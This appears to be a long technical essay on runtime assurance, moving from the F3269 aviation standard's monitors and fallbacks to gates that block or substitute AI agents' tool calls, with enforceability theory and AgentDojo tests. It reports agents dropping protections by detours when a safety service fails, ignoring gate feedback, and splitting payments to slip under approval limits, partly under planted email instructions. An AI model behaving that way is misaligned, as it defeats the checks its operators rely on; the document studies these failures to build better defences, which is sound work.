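Runtime assurance therefore keeps the same standard of proof but applies it to parts simple enough to meet it. Designers also need not treat the untrusted component as a complete unknown. Nagarajan and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which Hook and others propose giving a maker partial credit for assurance work it has already done on that component.

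Assigning a level to a person is harder. The pilot is the second fallback in the autopilot example but the untrusted component in another appendix, on ground collision avoidance. A footnote there explains that a licence provides some evidence of reliability but doesn't fully address the ways people fail. The standard defines a fallback as an assured function but lets a human be one, and it's unclear what evidence would qualify a pilot for level A. The autopilot design puts an automatic fallback ahead of the pilot, so it doesn't rely on such evidence alone. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of small drones in which a safety system that ran independently of the unassured autopilot could similarly start an emergency procedure either automatically or through the pilot.

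### What designers must do

In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement for compliance, and "should" marks a recommendation. Requirement RTAS-003 covers timing: designers must measure every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery and deal with the consequences.

The 2017 edition divided this time into stages. Suppose a drone is flying at 15 m/s towards a boundary it must not cross. The sensors and Input Manager take 0.2 seconds, the monitor and switch take 0.1, and the fallback takes another 0.2 to start braking. The drone covers 7.5 m in that half second. If it brakes at 3 m/s², it needs another 37.5 m to stop, so the fallback has to take over at least 45 m from the boundary.

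If the fallback is a remote pilot who needs three more seconds to react, the distance doubles to 90 m. A slow fallback therefore causes more false trips.

RTAS-004 requires designers to prevent harmful jolts when control switches from one controller to another. For example, an autopilot might be holding the nose hard down when the monitor intervenes. If the fallback immediately commanded a full climb, the sudden change could strain the airframe, even if each command were acceptable on its own.

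RF-002 requires the fallback's output to be available when the monitor selects it. A stored plan like the one in Black-Box Simplex would be ready, but a planner that started looking for an escape route only at that moment would not comply. Under RF-003, the fallback "should" inform the monitor when it can't provide an output. Although RF-003 is listed as a requirement, a strict reader could treat it as optional because of that word. That would be unwise in a system with several fallbacks, because the monitor needs this information to choose another one.

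SM-006 requires the monitor to support three changes of control: from the untrusted component to a fallback, from one fallback to another, and from a fallback back to the untrusted component. The original Simplex designs left the last of these to a person. The standard doesn't require every recovery to end with a return to the untrusted component, noting that this may be impossible or undesirable. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a cargo drone from the German Aerospace Center whose fallback ends the flight if the drone crosses its permitted boundary, to keep it from flying over populated areas.

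### What the standard only recommends

The standard recommends, but does not require, that designers choose a trigger threshold with an acceptable false-alarm rate, write that rate into the aircraft's specification, and prevent chattering. A monitor that interrupted every flight without cause could therefore still comply, as long as it kept the aircraft safe and switched smoothly.

This omission matters if people loosen or switch off checks that interrupt them too often. The standard already requires designers to set their own limits and thresholds, and it could have required them to set and justify a false-alarm rate in the same way. Engineers would then have to verify that rate as part of the specification. Letting designers choose the rate would also have preserved flexibility, which the committee may have wanted because a cargo drone can presumably tolerate more false alarms than a passenger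 aircraft.

Another recommendation is that designers should not use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed untrusted component. Suppose the monitor and fallback fail once in every 10,000 times the aircraft needs them, independently of whatever went wrong with the autopilot. If the autopilot does something dangerous once in 1,000 flight hours, the autopilot and its protection fail together about once in 10 million hours. If it does something dangerous every hour, they fail together about once in 10,000 hours, and the fallback interrupts the flight a thousand times more often.

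### How regulators treat machine learning now

When ASTM published the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial drones with functions of this kind. In 2024, the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposed using existing safety rules where they are adequate, starting with lower-risk uses and adopting suitable industry standards. It calls for different safety methods for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, and "learning" AI, which continues to adapt, as the autopilot in the F3269 appendix does.

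An FAA report published in June 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, assesses runtime assurance as one way to reduce the risks of machine learning. It still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

A second report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), shows how a regulator might combine the two kinds of assurance. The FAA sponsored the report, but it is not FAA policy. Its example is a hypothetical level A system that keeps an aircraft on the runway centre line after touchdown. Three cameras each feed a neural network that estimates the aircraft's position and heading, and a conventional flight management system uses these estimates to steer.

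Most of Paul and colleagues' safety argument concerns the networks' requirements, training data and tests before flight. But they accept that a network may give a wrong answer when an ordinary image is unlike any in its training data, and that requirements on the network can't prevent this. They therefore also require the flight management system to announce a failure if the three estimates disagree for 10 cycles in a row.

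An announcement may be enough when a pilot is ready to steer. The report also covers a version with no human, in which an aircraft rolling down a runway would need another source of steering commands, as F3269 would require. Comparing the three networks could also miss an error they all share. The network used in the report had an average squared error of 15.7 on night images, compared with less than 4 on morning, afternoon and overcast images, so three copies might well be wrong together after dark.

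European rules are also unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025. Public comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to respond to them. A second proposal is due to apply the rules to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage unexpected behaviour after an AI system enters service. A runtime monitor could be part of the answer, although the paper doesn't mention runtime assurance by name. The paper also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough alone.

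SAE International and EUROCAE are still writing the main industry standard for developing machine learning in aircraft, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Their slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target after a first ballot had produced about 1,800 comments. In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

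The draft covers development of the network itself, so it could complement F3269, which covers the parts around the network. But the first edition will apply only to networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and only up to level C. That excludes the F3269 appendix's autopilot, which learns in flight. EUROCAE expects to publish an analysis in mid-2027 of what reinforcement learning would require.

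## Substitute actions at the gate of an AI agent

An AI agent that works with emails, payments and files can usually wait, unlike an aircraft in flight, so its designers can choose between blocking an unsafe action and replacing it. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that existing safety checks for such agents mainly detect and refuse unsafe actions, without offering an alternative.

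Suppose a small company gives an AI assistant access to its email, bank account and shared files. The assistant has to send a customer a report, pay a supplier and clear space on a full drive. If a gate refuses all three actions, a person has to do the work. A gate that substitutes safer actions could save some of that work, depending on the substitutes.

### Where the gate sits

To pay a bill, a language model writes a tool call, a request that names a tool and gives details such as the payee and the amount. An ordinary program then reads the call and contacts the bank. The gate sits between the model and this program, so it can stop or change a call before the program acts on it. *Agentao* (Jin and Jiao, 2026) describes software for running agents that keeps the model's proposals separate from what the host program authorises.

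The gate works only if the assistant has no other way to do what the gated tool does. For example, a gate on the "delete file" tool gives no protection if the assistant can also run a system command that deletes files.

Gates have more to check as agents gain tools that can change things outside the agent. Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, cite a survey of about 177,000 tools for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The share of tools that could do this rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. They propose, but have not built, a gate that can allow, suppress or modify a call, or ask the user to confirm it first.

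A gate could also intervene before or after the call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists seven possible points, from the agent's first plan to the final log entry. The critical point is when the call leaves the company's own system. Until then, the gate can replace the action without repairing anything. Afterwards, the company can only try to compensate for the effects, and some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone.

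### Four substitutes

| Proposed action | Substitute | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send an email | Save it as a draft | The text, recipient and attachment | The customer doesn't receive it yet |
| Pay a bill | Hold the payment for approval | The payee, amount and reference | The supplier waits, and the payment may be late |
| Delete a file | Move it to recoverable storage | A tidy folder | The file still takes up space somewhere |
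| Send a customer's identity number to an outside service | Send a token that stands for the number | The service can still tell customers apart | The service can't look up the real number |

These substitutes leave different amounts of work for people. Once the old files are in recoverable storage, the assistant can move on, and nobody has to do anything unless a file turns out to be needed. But a person still has to send a drafted email or release a held payment. If nobody checks the drafts folder, the customer gets no email, just as if the gate had blocked it.

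A substitute can also look right but fail to achieve the task's purpose. For example, moving files to recoverable storage frees no space if that storage is on the same full drive.

Replacing one action may make another one wrong. Suppose the assistant proposes a payment and an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way. If the gate holds the payment but lets the email through, the email is false. *HALO* (2026) addresses a similar problem, in which the facts behind an action change while the model is still writing its response. Its example is a drone agent that returns a notice to the operator, a sensor report, a flight action and a status message about that action. If the map changes, the method blocks the flight action and the status message but keeps the parts that are still valid. An office gate would also need a record of which actions depend on which.

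### Rules with a ready-made alternative

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing rules about agents. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. In the paper's example, a rule checks before any money transfer whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, requires the user to confirm.

AgentSpec has four responses:

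- `stop` ends the task.
- `user_inspection` asks a person whether to proceed.
- `invoke_action` carries out an action that the rule's author chose in advance.
- `llm_self_examine` tells the model which rule it broke and has it propose a corrective action.

When the assistant tries to delete a file, the office could use `invoke_action` to move it to recoverable storage instead. With `llm_self_examine`, the replacement comes from the same model that proposed the bad action, so the replacement needs checking like any other proposal.

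Wang and colleagues tested the language on three types of agent, but two of the tests mainly measured asking and stopping. In the first, they gave a programming agent 750 risky requests. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. Another 58 did not contain the flaw that the request asked for, so the rules caught about 91% of the remaining 364. A person then read each flagged program and let about one in six through as harmless, so these were false trips.

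In the second test, rules stopped a simulated household robot from carrying out dangerous instructions, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without the rules, the robot had completed up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With them it completed none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

The driving test came closest to substitution. When another vehicle was less than 10 m ahead, one rule changed the distances the car kept when following, yielding and overtaking, so the car adjusted its driving and kept going. With the handwritten rules, the car obeyed the law in every run of eight scenarios.

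Wang and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1, then a leading model, write the rules. Its driving rules worked in only five of the eight scenarios, and one rule made the car stop suddenly whenever an obstacle was within 5 m. When given a vague instruction about dangerous pouring, o1 wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a plant. A company that generates its rules automatically may therefore get a gate that mostly blocks actions, even if its rule language allows the gate to substitute safe ones.

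### Rewriting the details of a call

Tallam proposes six responses besides allowing or denying an action. The gate can pause the action, escalate it to someone with more authority, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll back what the agent has already done.

Only Modify substitutes an action directly. Suppose the assistant is about to send a customer's identity number to an outside mailing service.

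1. The assistant writes the call, which the gate intercepts before it leaves the system.
2. The gate detects the identity number in the call.
3. A rewriting function r turns the proposed action a into a′ = r(a), with "customer-4471" in place of the number.
4. The gate sends a′ and returns it to the assistant "as if it had been the original".

From then on, the assistant works with the token. This is enough if the service only has to tell customers apart, but the call fails if the service has to match the number against tax records. Whoever writes the rewriting rule therefore has to know what each tool does with each detail, which is harder than recognising an identity number.

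The gate can achieve a similar result by narrowing permissions, without changing the call. If the assistant asks to open the whole accounts folder but needs only one invoice, the gate can give it access to that invoice alone.

Tallam tested the decision-making component, which took a few microseconds per decision, but did not test the whole system with a live agent. It is therefore unknown how often a rewritten call still accomplishes the task.

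### When one correction invalidates another check

An action often has to pass several gates, and a correction by one gate can make another's earlier approval out of date. In *One Gate Is Not Enough*, Besanson (2026) studies this problem in a simulated purchasing system with three gates, which check whether the agent has authority for an order, whether the budget covers it and whether the data behind it are sound. The data gate can replace a faulty figure with one from trusted records. The budget gate can reduce an order to the largest quantity the company can afford.

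Suppose the office assistant orders 100 toner cartridges at a recorded price of $9 each. The total is $900, which is within its $1,000 limit. But the recorded price is out of date, so the data gate substitutes the current price of $12, which raises the total to $1,200. If the authority gate checked only the original order, the purchase goes through at $200 over the limit.

Besanson's remedy is to make the corrections, recalculate every figure that depends on them, and run every gate again on the final action. Besanson tested this in simulation, with limits set between the totals before and after correction. In one run of 10,164 decisions, checking only once let through 239 orders that broke the limit, while checking again let through none in that run or in 29 others. Since Besanson designed the test to provoke the failure, it doesn't show how often real companies would encounter the failure.

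The result also depends on which correction comes first. The table shows both corrections applied to the toner order, with a budget of $1,000 and a true price of $12.

| Recorded price | Correct the price first | Apply the budget first |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | 83 cartridges for $996 | 100 cartridges for $1,200 |
| $20 | 83 cartridges for $996 | 50 cartridges for $600 |

If the budget gate runs first, it uses the wrong price, so the company either overspends or buys less than it could afford. A final check would prevent the overspending by holding the order, but it would not detect a needlessly small order. Besanson tried both sequences on 243 combinations of quantities, prices and budgets, and the results differed in 86.

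A correction that suits one task may be useless for another. The office can manage with 83 cartridges instead of 100, but if it pays only $1,000 of a $1,200 bill, it still owes $200.

The trusted records can also be wrong. Besanson's data gate stores figures that pass its checks and may later use them as substitutes. In simulations of daily orders, an average of 14.7 substitutions per run used a figure from an undetected error. Trusting a figure only after three consistent readings in a row cut the average to 0.2.

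In the office, a fraudster might persuade someone to change a supplier's account number in the company's records. A gate that corrects payments to match those records would then replace the right account number with the fraudster's. A gate that only blocks mismatched payments would delay the payment instead of misdirecting it.

### Finding another route without losing the protection

Agents also find their own, sometimes dangerous, substitutes when a tool fails. Suppose the company requires a scan for confidential data before the assistant sends a report. If the scanner is down, the assistant may find a way to send the report without a scan. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 12 tasks that involved files, uploads and databases. When they made the protective service fail, the agents then dropped a protection in 41 of 249 runs, compared with 9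 of 247 runs with failures in random places. In 39 of these 50 runs the agent still completed the task, so checking only the result would have missed the problem.

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, attaches each safety requirement to an effect instead of a particular tool or sequence of steps. For the office, one requirement might be that nobody deletes a file unless an identical copy exists elsewhere. If the backup service fails while the assistant is clearing the drive, ARGUS would work as follows:

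1. It refuses the deletion and reports that the copy is missing.
2. The assistant proposes another route, such as copying the file with an ordinary tool and then deleting the original.
3. ARGUS tries the whole plan on temporary copies of the files. It would reject a plan that deleted the original first.
4. If the plan passes, ARGUS gives it a single-use approval tied to the current state of the files.
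5. ARGUS checks again before each real step. If the file has changed in the meantime, the assistant needs a new approval.

The untrusted agent therefore writes the substitute plan and a trusted program checks it, as in Black-Box Simplex. But ARGUS doesn't keep an earlier checked plan to fall back on. If the assistant can't find an acceptable route, the file stays where it is, which is usually harmless. If a step fails partway through the plan, ARGUS stops and reports what the assistant has done so far, which could leave a bank transfer half finished.

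Ma and colleagues compared three set-ups in 864 runs with four models, 288 runs per set-up. The first had no defence, the second had a gate that blocked unsafe actions with a generic message, and the third had the same gate but also told the agent how to recover. All 97 losses of protection happened in the set-up with no defence.

The amount of work the agents finished differed between the gates. When the protective service failed, DeepSeek Flash completed 28 of 36 tasks with blocking alone and all 35 with guidance. GPT-4o mini, an older model, completed 9 of 35 with blocking alone and 21 of 33 with guidance, although that gain could be due to chance. Guidance helped Qwen Plus less, and DeepSeek V4 Pro finished nearly every task even with blocking alone.

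This is useful evidence for substitution because the agents had the same tools in all three set-ups, including those needed to recover. They carried out only 21 plans that ARGUS had approved in advance, so much of the gain probably came from learning what was missing and how to provide it.

### Whether to tell the agent

A gate could hide a substitution by reporting that the original action succeeded. If the assistant receives the message "payment sent" while the payment is still waiting for approval, it may tell the supplier to expect the money, mark the invoice as paid and use the wrong balance to plan its next payment.

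Tallam's Modify avoids this by putting the replacement in the assistant's own record. The record is then accurate, but it contains an action the assistant didn't choose. An assistant that tried to send a report may find that it saved a draft instead, treat this as its own error and try to send the report again. A hidden change is less risky when the action still has the same effect, as when a token works in place of an identity number.

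Telling the agent why its action was rejected can help it find a better one. In the block-stacking experiment that Samani and Atkeson describe, GPT-4 received the reasons for each rejection and revised the rejected plans, which raised the number of valid plans from 40 to 88 out of 100. Guidance also improved results in ARGUS.

But an agent may ignore the gate's feedback. In a separate experiment, Ma and colleagues found that an agent went ahead with an unprotected action in 68 of 1,296 runs despite genuine feedback that the protection was missing. The gate therefore has to keep checking actions after giving feedback.

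An explanation also reveals where the limit is. If the assistant learns that payments above $1,000 need approval, it may split a $1,500 bill into two payments of $750, either to be helpful or because it is following instructions in a malicious email. A limit on the total paid to each supplier would catch the split in either case, but only if the gate keeps track of earlier payments. Tallam argues that gates need this memory because a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one.

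When a substitute changes the effect of an action, telling the agent about the substitution seems the better default. A false report can cause the agent to make further mistakes, and the gate can still catch an unsafe action if the agent responds badly to a true report.

Whatever the agent learns, the log should keep its original proposal. Samani and Atkeson point out that measuring a model's reliability requires recording its output before other components change it. In the block-stacking experiment, counting only the final plans would have made GPT-4 look more than twice as reliable as it was.

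### The office's recoverable set

An action can be safe today and still make a failure unavoidable later, just as a car can be clear of a wall but moving too fast to stop in time. Suppose the company's account holds $6,000 and must never fall below $2,000. A $3,000 tax payment will go out on Friday and can't be canceled, and no money will come in before then. If the assistant pays a $1,500 bill today, the balance is still $4,500, but on Friday it falls to $1,500. If the gate holds the bill, the balance on Friday is $3,000.

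*SiLR* (2026) simulates each tool call one step ahead before allowing it. A check of only the balance right after the payment would approve the bill.

Pandya and colleagues define a longer check that resembles the recoverable set. They use a margin ℓ, which here is the balance minus $2,000, and give each situation z the value

V(z) = max over policies of [min over time of ℓ].

A policy is a rule for choosing every later action. V is the smallest margin the company will ever have if the agent follows the safest policy from now on. A situation is safe if V is at least zero. Over the days up to Friday, V is −$500 if the assistant pays the bill and $1,000 if the gate holds it. Because V is defined over every possible policy, the set of safe situations is closer to a shield's winning region than to a recoverable set.

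Pandya and colleagues trained both a monitor that estimates this value and a fallback that chooses a safer action. In simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance, the combination was safer and performed better than checks that only flag and block. But both parts are learned approximations, so they come without a proof. They also rely on the text the agent has seen, so if that text doesn't mention the tax payment, the bill looks safe.

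The simpler office substitutes may also stay safe for only a limited time. Recoverable storage that empties itself after 30 days protects a file only until then. Holding a payment may be harmless until its due date, but leaving a warning about a dangerous product unsent could do harm within hours. Unlike a Simplex fallback, many office substitutes only give a person time to act. If too many drafts and payments pile up, that person may become as overloaded as Waymo's remote operators were during the power cut.

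### Whether anyone has proved a substitute safe

| Design | Source of the substitute | Support for its safety |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec's `invoke_action` | The rule's author | Driving tests in eight scenarios |
| Modify | The author of the rewriting function | An argument from the design, without a formal proof |
| Corrections in *One Gate Is Not Enough* | Trusted records or a budget calculation | A proof, under stated assumptions, that the final action passes every gate |
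| ARGUS | The agent itself | Checks before each step, and no losses of protection in tests |
| *From Refusal to Recovery* | A trained fallback | Tests in simulation |

None of these designs has a proof that the whole system stays safe, as Simplex does. Besanson's proof comes closest, but it covers only whether the action passes the gates, and the gates' rules may be wrong.

That proof also assumes that nothing relevant changes between the last check and the action. This is a risky assumption for a payment that someone approves on Monday and the bank sends on Wednesday. Ma and colleagues tested 112 scripted cases in which permission for an action became invalid before execution, for example because it expired or someone withdrew it. A version of ARGUS that checked again at the moment of action rejected all 112, while a version that relied on the earlier permission rejected none.

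Some substitute actions in office work should be easy to verify in a narrow sense. For recoverable storage, engineers would have to prove that the stored file is identical to the original and that nothing deletes it for 30 days. They wouldn't need to model physics, as they would for an aircraft. Listing everything that could make the substitute harmful is harder. For example, a customer might have needed the report that morning. Samani and Atkeson note that many requirements on a language model's output have no independently verified check, or only one that is too resource-intensive to run.

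*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) says a stronger guarantee would require a safety specification for the system, a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification in that model. The world model should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and overestimate them where possible, but it can leave out other details.

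For the bank account, this could be fairly simple. The specification is that the balance stays above $2,000, the world model lists the scheduled payments, and the verifier subtracts them from the balance. But the definition of a guarantee doesn't supply a substitute for a payment that fails the check. The company would have to choose one and verify it in the same way. Holding the payment passes if the specification covers only the balance. If the specification also requires the office to stay open, and the payment is for electricity, the world model has to include the chance that the supplier cuts off the power, and holding the payment might fail too.

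## What substitution can and cannot enforce

A gate that can substitute actions can enforce some rules that a gate that can only block them can't. But when an agent's payments and emails take effect at once and blocking them does no harm, substitution doesn't let the gate enforce any additional rules, though it can still make the gate's mistakes less harmful.

### Monitors that can only halt

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analyses monitors that watch a program step by step and terminate it when its next step would break a rule. Firewalls and many operating-system protections fit this description. The monitor has information about what the program has done so far, but not about what it will do later.

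One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program must not send a message after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the first read, then stops the program at its next attempt to send.

Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A run that breaks such a rule does so at a definite point, and nothing the program does later can repair the breach. A rule that a seller must eventually deliver whatever a customer has paid for is not a safety property, because the seller could always still deliver later. The monitor can never detect a definite breach of that rule, and stopping the seller wouldn't produce the goods.

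Schneider discusses a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource. The deadline makes this a safety property, but a monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce it, because time keeps passing after the program stops. The monitor could enforce the same limit counted in program steps, since a halted program takes no more steps, but the user could still wait forever without the rule being broken.

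Schneider thought that replacing an unacceptable step with an acceptable one was "not materially different" from halting the program. Later work showed that editing a program's actions can change what a monitor is able to enforce if the monitor can also hold those actions back.

### Soundness and transparency

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) first defined what it means to enforce a rule. Soundness requires everything that takes effect to obey the rule. Its version of transparency requires the monitor to preserve the meaning of actions that already obey the rule, but not necessarily their exact form.

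Suppose an office assistant must not send emails after opening a confidential file. The table compares four possible gates.

| Gate | Sound? | Transparent? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks every email | Yes | No |
| Allows every email | No | Yes |
| Saves every email as a draft | Yes | No |
| Blocks emails only after the assistant opens the file | Yes | Yes |

As the first two gates show, either property is easy to achieve alone.

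Transparency is stricter when fewer actions count as equivalent. Closing a file twice may have the same effect as closing it once, so a monitor could drop the second command and still be transparent. Ligatti and colleagues also define a stricter version, in which every permitted action must take effect before the monitor handles the next one. They note that interactive programs usually need this because such programs wait for the result of one action before continuing.

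### Holding actions back

An edit automaton is a monitor that can suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. Ligatti and colleagues illustrate insertion with a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket either before or after they board. If a passenger boards without having shown a ticket, the automaton inserts the action of showing one. If the passenger then shows a ticket anyway, no harm is done, because showing it twice counts the same as showing it once.

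Suppression is more useful when an action is acceptable only when paired with another. Suppose customers in a market must pay for the apples they take, and one customer takes three. If a halting monitor allows this, the customer may leave without paying, but if it stops the customer, it may prevent an honest purchase.

The edit automaton instead records "take three" without carrying it out. If the next action is "pay for three", the automaton carries out both together. If the customer does something else, it issues a warning and abandons the purchase. Databases use the same method to ensure that a transaction happens completely or not at all.

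For programs that always finish, this method can enforce any rule that a computer can check on a single run and that permits doing nothing. The automaton holds back the program's actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then releases them.

Rules are harder to enforce on programs that may run forever. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives the example of a rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. Suppose the program always opens the next resource before closing the previous one. It obeys the rule because it eventually closes every resource, but one is always still open. The automaton therefore never reaches a point where it can safely release the actions it has held back.

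A monitor that holds actions back must also let the program continue as if they had happened. This can work for changes inside a database, but Ligatti and colleagues point out that it fails for email. The monitor can't hold an email until it has checked whether the program misuses the reply, because there is no reply until the email is sent. Sarwar and colleagues likewise consider enforcers that only buffer and delay actions unsuitable for reactive systems.

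If permitted actions must take effect one by one, a monitor that suppresses and inserts actions can enforce no more than one that halts the program. The 2003 report proves that, for programs that may attempt any sequence of actions, both can enforce only safety properties. Once a monitor has altered the suspicious beginning of a sequence, it can't restore the original if the rest turns out to be acceptable.

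### When an action cannot be taken back

*What Can Be Enforced?* reaches a similar result for AI agents. Its example is an assistant whose emails and payments the gate can't undo.

The paper proves that such a gate can soundly and transparently enforce a rule only if the rule is a safety property and the gate can determine from the history whether the next action would break the rule. A daily limit on transfers to each recipient meets both conditions, as does a ban on sending anything after the user withdraws permission.

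A rule that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation doesn't. When the assistant proposes a payment, the gate has four options, and none of them works:

- **Allow the payment.** The confirmation may never come, and the gate can't get the money back.
- **Block it.** The confirmation might have come, in which case the gate has blocked a permitted payment and isn't transparent.
- **Substitute a different action**, such as a draft payment. This alters a permitted payment too, so it fails for the same reason as blocking.
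- **Substitute an equivalent payment.** This has the same risk as allowing the original.

An edit automaton can enforce the rule by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives. An office could do this if the confirmation is a manager's signature, but not if it is the supplier's receipt, because the supplier issues the receipt only after being paid.

The office could instead choose a safety rule that comes close, such as "no new payment while an earlier one is unconfirmed". A gate can enforce this rule by blocking, so at most one payment is unconfirmed at any time. But one slow supplier then delays payments to all the others.

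A gate that substitutes a safe action still can't produce a missing confirmation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes the same limit in a gate that refuses wrong bookings and lets the agent continue. That gate can prevent a wrong booking but can't make the agent place the right one, so the remaining failures are bookings the agent never made.

*What Can Be Enforced?* assumes that blocking is always safe, and the finding that substitution adds no enforceable rules depends on that assumption. The finding therefore doesn't apply to an aircraft in flight, and it applies poorly to a half-finished bank transfer.

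The paper also examines whether a program can tell if a set of rules mistakenly never stops anything. No program can do this for every set of rules if the rules may use two counters that can be raised, lowered and tested for zero. A program can always do it for simpler rules, including spending limits and bans on sending after permission ends. Their counters only go up, so the program can stop counting once a total passes the limit. Each recipient also has a separate total, so checking one recipient is enough.

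### Making false trips cheaper

A gate can check a spending limit exactly, so it can avoid blocking permitted payments. But a rule against emailing personal information to strangers needs a judge that can recognise personal information, typically another language model. The judge gives each action a risk score, and the gate blocks actions that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more violations but also blocks more permitted actions.

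Any given information sets a minimum rate of false trips for each rate of missed violations, however cleverly the information is used. That minimum can be high. In a test for *What Can Be Enforced?*, 23 judges scored 132 instructions (97 legitimate and 35 attacks) from AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that encounter malicious instructions planted in the material they read.

To meet a target of missing at most 5% of attacks, every judge had to block everything, because the sample contained too few attacks to justify a less cautious setting. At a 10% target, the model Gemma 2 9B missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

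Substitution can reduce the useful work lost when a gate wrongly stops permitted actions. Suppose the gate stops a fraction α of these actions, and each block loses one unit of work. If a substitute loses at most ℓ units, where ℓ is between 0 and 1, the average loss per permitted action is at most ℓα instead of α. For example, if the gate wrongly blocks 100 of 1,000 permitted emails, 100 units are lost. If saving an email as a draft loses only 30% as much as blocking it, the loss is 30 units. If nobody opens the drafts folder, ℓ is 1 and substitution saves nothing.

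The proof requires each substitute to keep the whole history of actions within the rule. Suppose the daily limit for a supplier is $1,000, and the assistant has already paid $900 and proposes to pay another $300. Replacing the $300 with $100 keeps the total within the limit. Replacing it with a standard instalment of $150 does not, even though $150 may look harmless by itself. Besanson's remedy of running every gate again on the corrected action would catch the second case.

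The proof also assumes that a substitute is never worse than a block. That is reasonable for a draft, but not for a payment that a gate redirects to the wrong account. It may not hold for a needless fly-up either, if the pilot would have preferred no intervention.

### What the agent does after a block

An agent may respond to a block by giving up, trying again or finding another route. The false-trip rate in a test without the gate therefore doesn't determine how much useful work will be lost when the gate is in use.

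*What Can Be Enforced?* proves this with two systems that behave identically until a gate intervenes. To illustrate with hypothetical numbers, suppose two assistants each take two actions. The first action has a 20% chance of breaking the rule, and if the gate allows it, the second action is always harmless. The judge gives every action the same score, so its scores can't help distinguish harmless actions from those that break the rule.

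A gate that must let no violations through has to block the first action every time. Assistant A then always proposes something harmless, so the gate can allow it. Assistant B has a 20% chance of proposing another violation, so the gate has to block its second action every time too. On average, the gate blocks 0.8 harmless actions per run for A and 1.6 for B. Testing without the gate could not reveal this difference, because the two assistants differ only after a block.

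The paper gives a rule for deciding when to block that takes the response into account. The gate should block an action when

λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ.

p is the probability that the action breaks the rule, λ is the weight given to a violation, and w is the loss from blocking a harmless action. The left side is the expected immediate harm that blocking prevents minus the expected useful work immediately lost. Γ is the additional loss expected later if the gate blocks the action instead of allowing it, including losses from later violations and false trips.

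If p is 20%, λ is 50 and w is 5, the left side is 10 − 4 = 6. If blocking doesn't change what happens next, Γ is 0 and the gate should block. If a blocked agent tends to try something riskier, Γ might be 8, and the gate should allow the action. If a blocked agent tends to abandon an attack, Γ is negative, and the gate should block even some actions that look fairly harmless.

The formula covers only allowing and blocking. A substitute that met the agent's goal might lower the later cost by making the agent less likely to try another route, but a confusing substitute could raise that cost.

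It also helps if the gate keeps track of the scores of proposals it has blocked. In a small model in the paper, a retry had a 60% chance of being a violation if the gate had blocked a high-scoring proposal, but only 2% if it had blocked a low-scoring one, even though the judge gave both retries the same score. With unsafe runs limited to 5%, a gate that kept track of the first score blocked an average of 0.55 harmless proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for a gate that used only a fixed threshold.

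### The price of blocking in a live test

The paper also tested gates on a running agent. The agent, a small, older model called Qwen2.5 7B, worked through AgentDojo tasks in banking, Slack messaging, travel and general office work that contained planted instructions meant to redirect it. Each set-up ran for 949 episodes. The two gates used different judges and thresholds.

| | No gate | Lighter gate | Stricter gate |
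|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls blocked | 0% | 12% | 78% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 4.7% | 3.2% | 0.4% |
| Tasks completed | 25.4% | 24.3% | 18.0% |

The stricter gate stopped nearly all the successful attacks, but the agent completed about three-quarters as many tasks as it did without the gate. The lighter gate reduced task completion only slightly, but its effect on attacks across all the tasks could have been due to chance.

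Both gates only blocked actions, so the experiment shows how many tasks were lost to blocking, but not how many of them a gate with the same judge and threshold could have saved by substituting safe actions.

The loss was clearest in general office work, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85% of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4% to 16.3%. In banking it blocked 91% of calls, but completion hardly changed, from 38.2% to 37.5%. As with shields, the number of interventions is a poor guide to how much useful work they prevent.

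A judge that scored well on a fixed test didn't necessarily reduce attacks either. Gemma 2 9B, the reference judge in the earlier scoring test, did not significantly reduce successful attacks on the banking and Slack tasks at any of three thresholds. At its strictest setting in banking, it blocked 35% of calls but reduced successful attacks only from 12 to 9 out of 144, while task completion fell from 41% to 33%.

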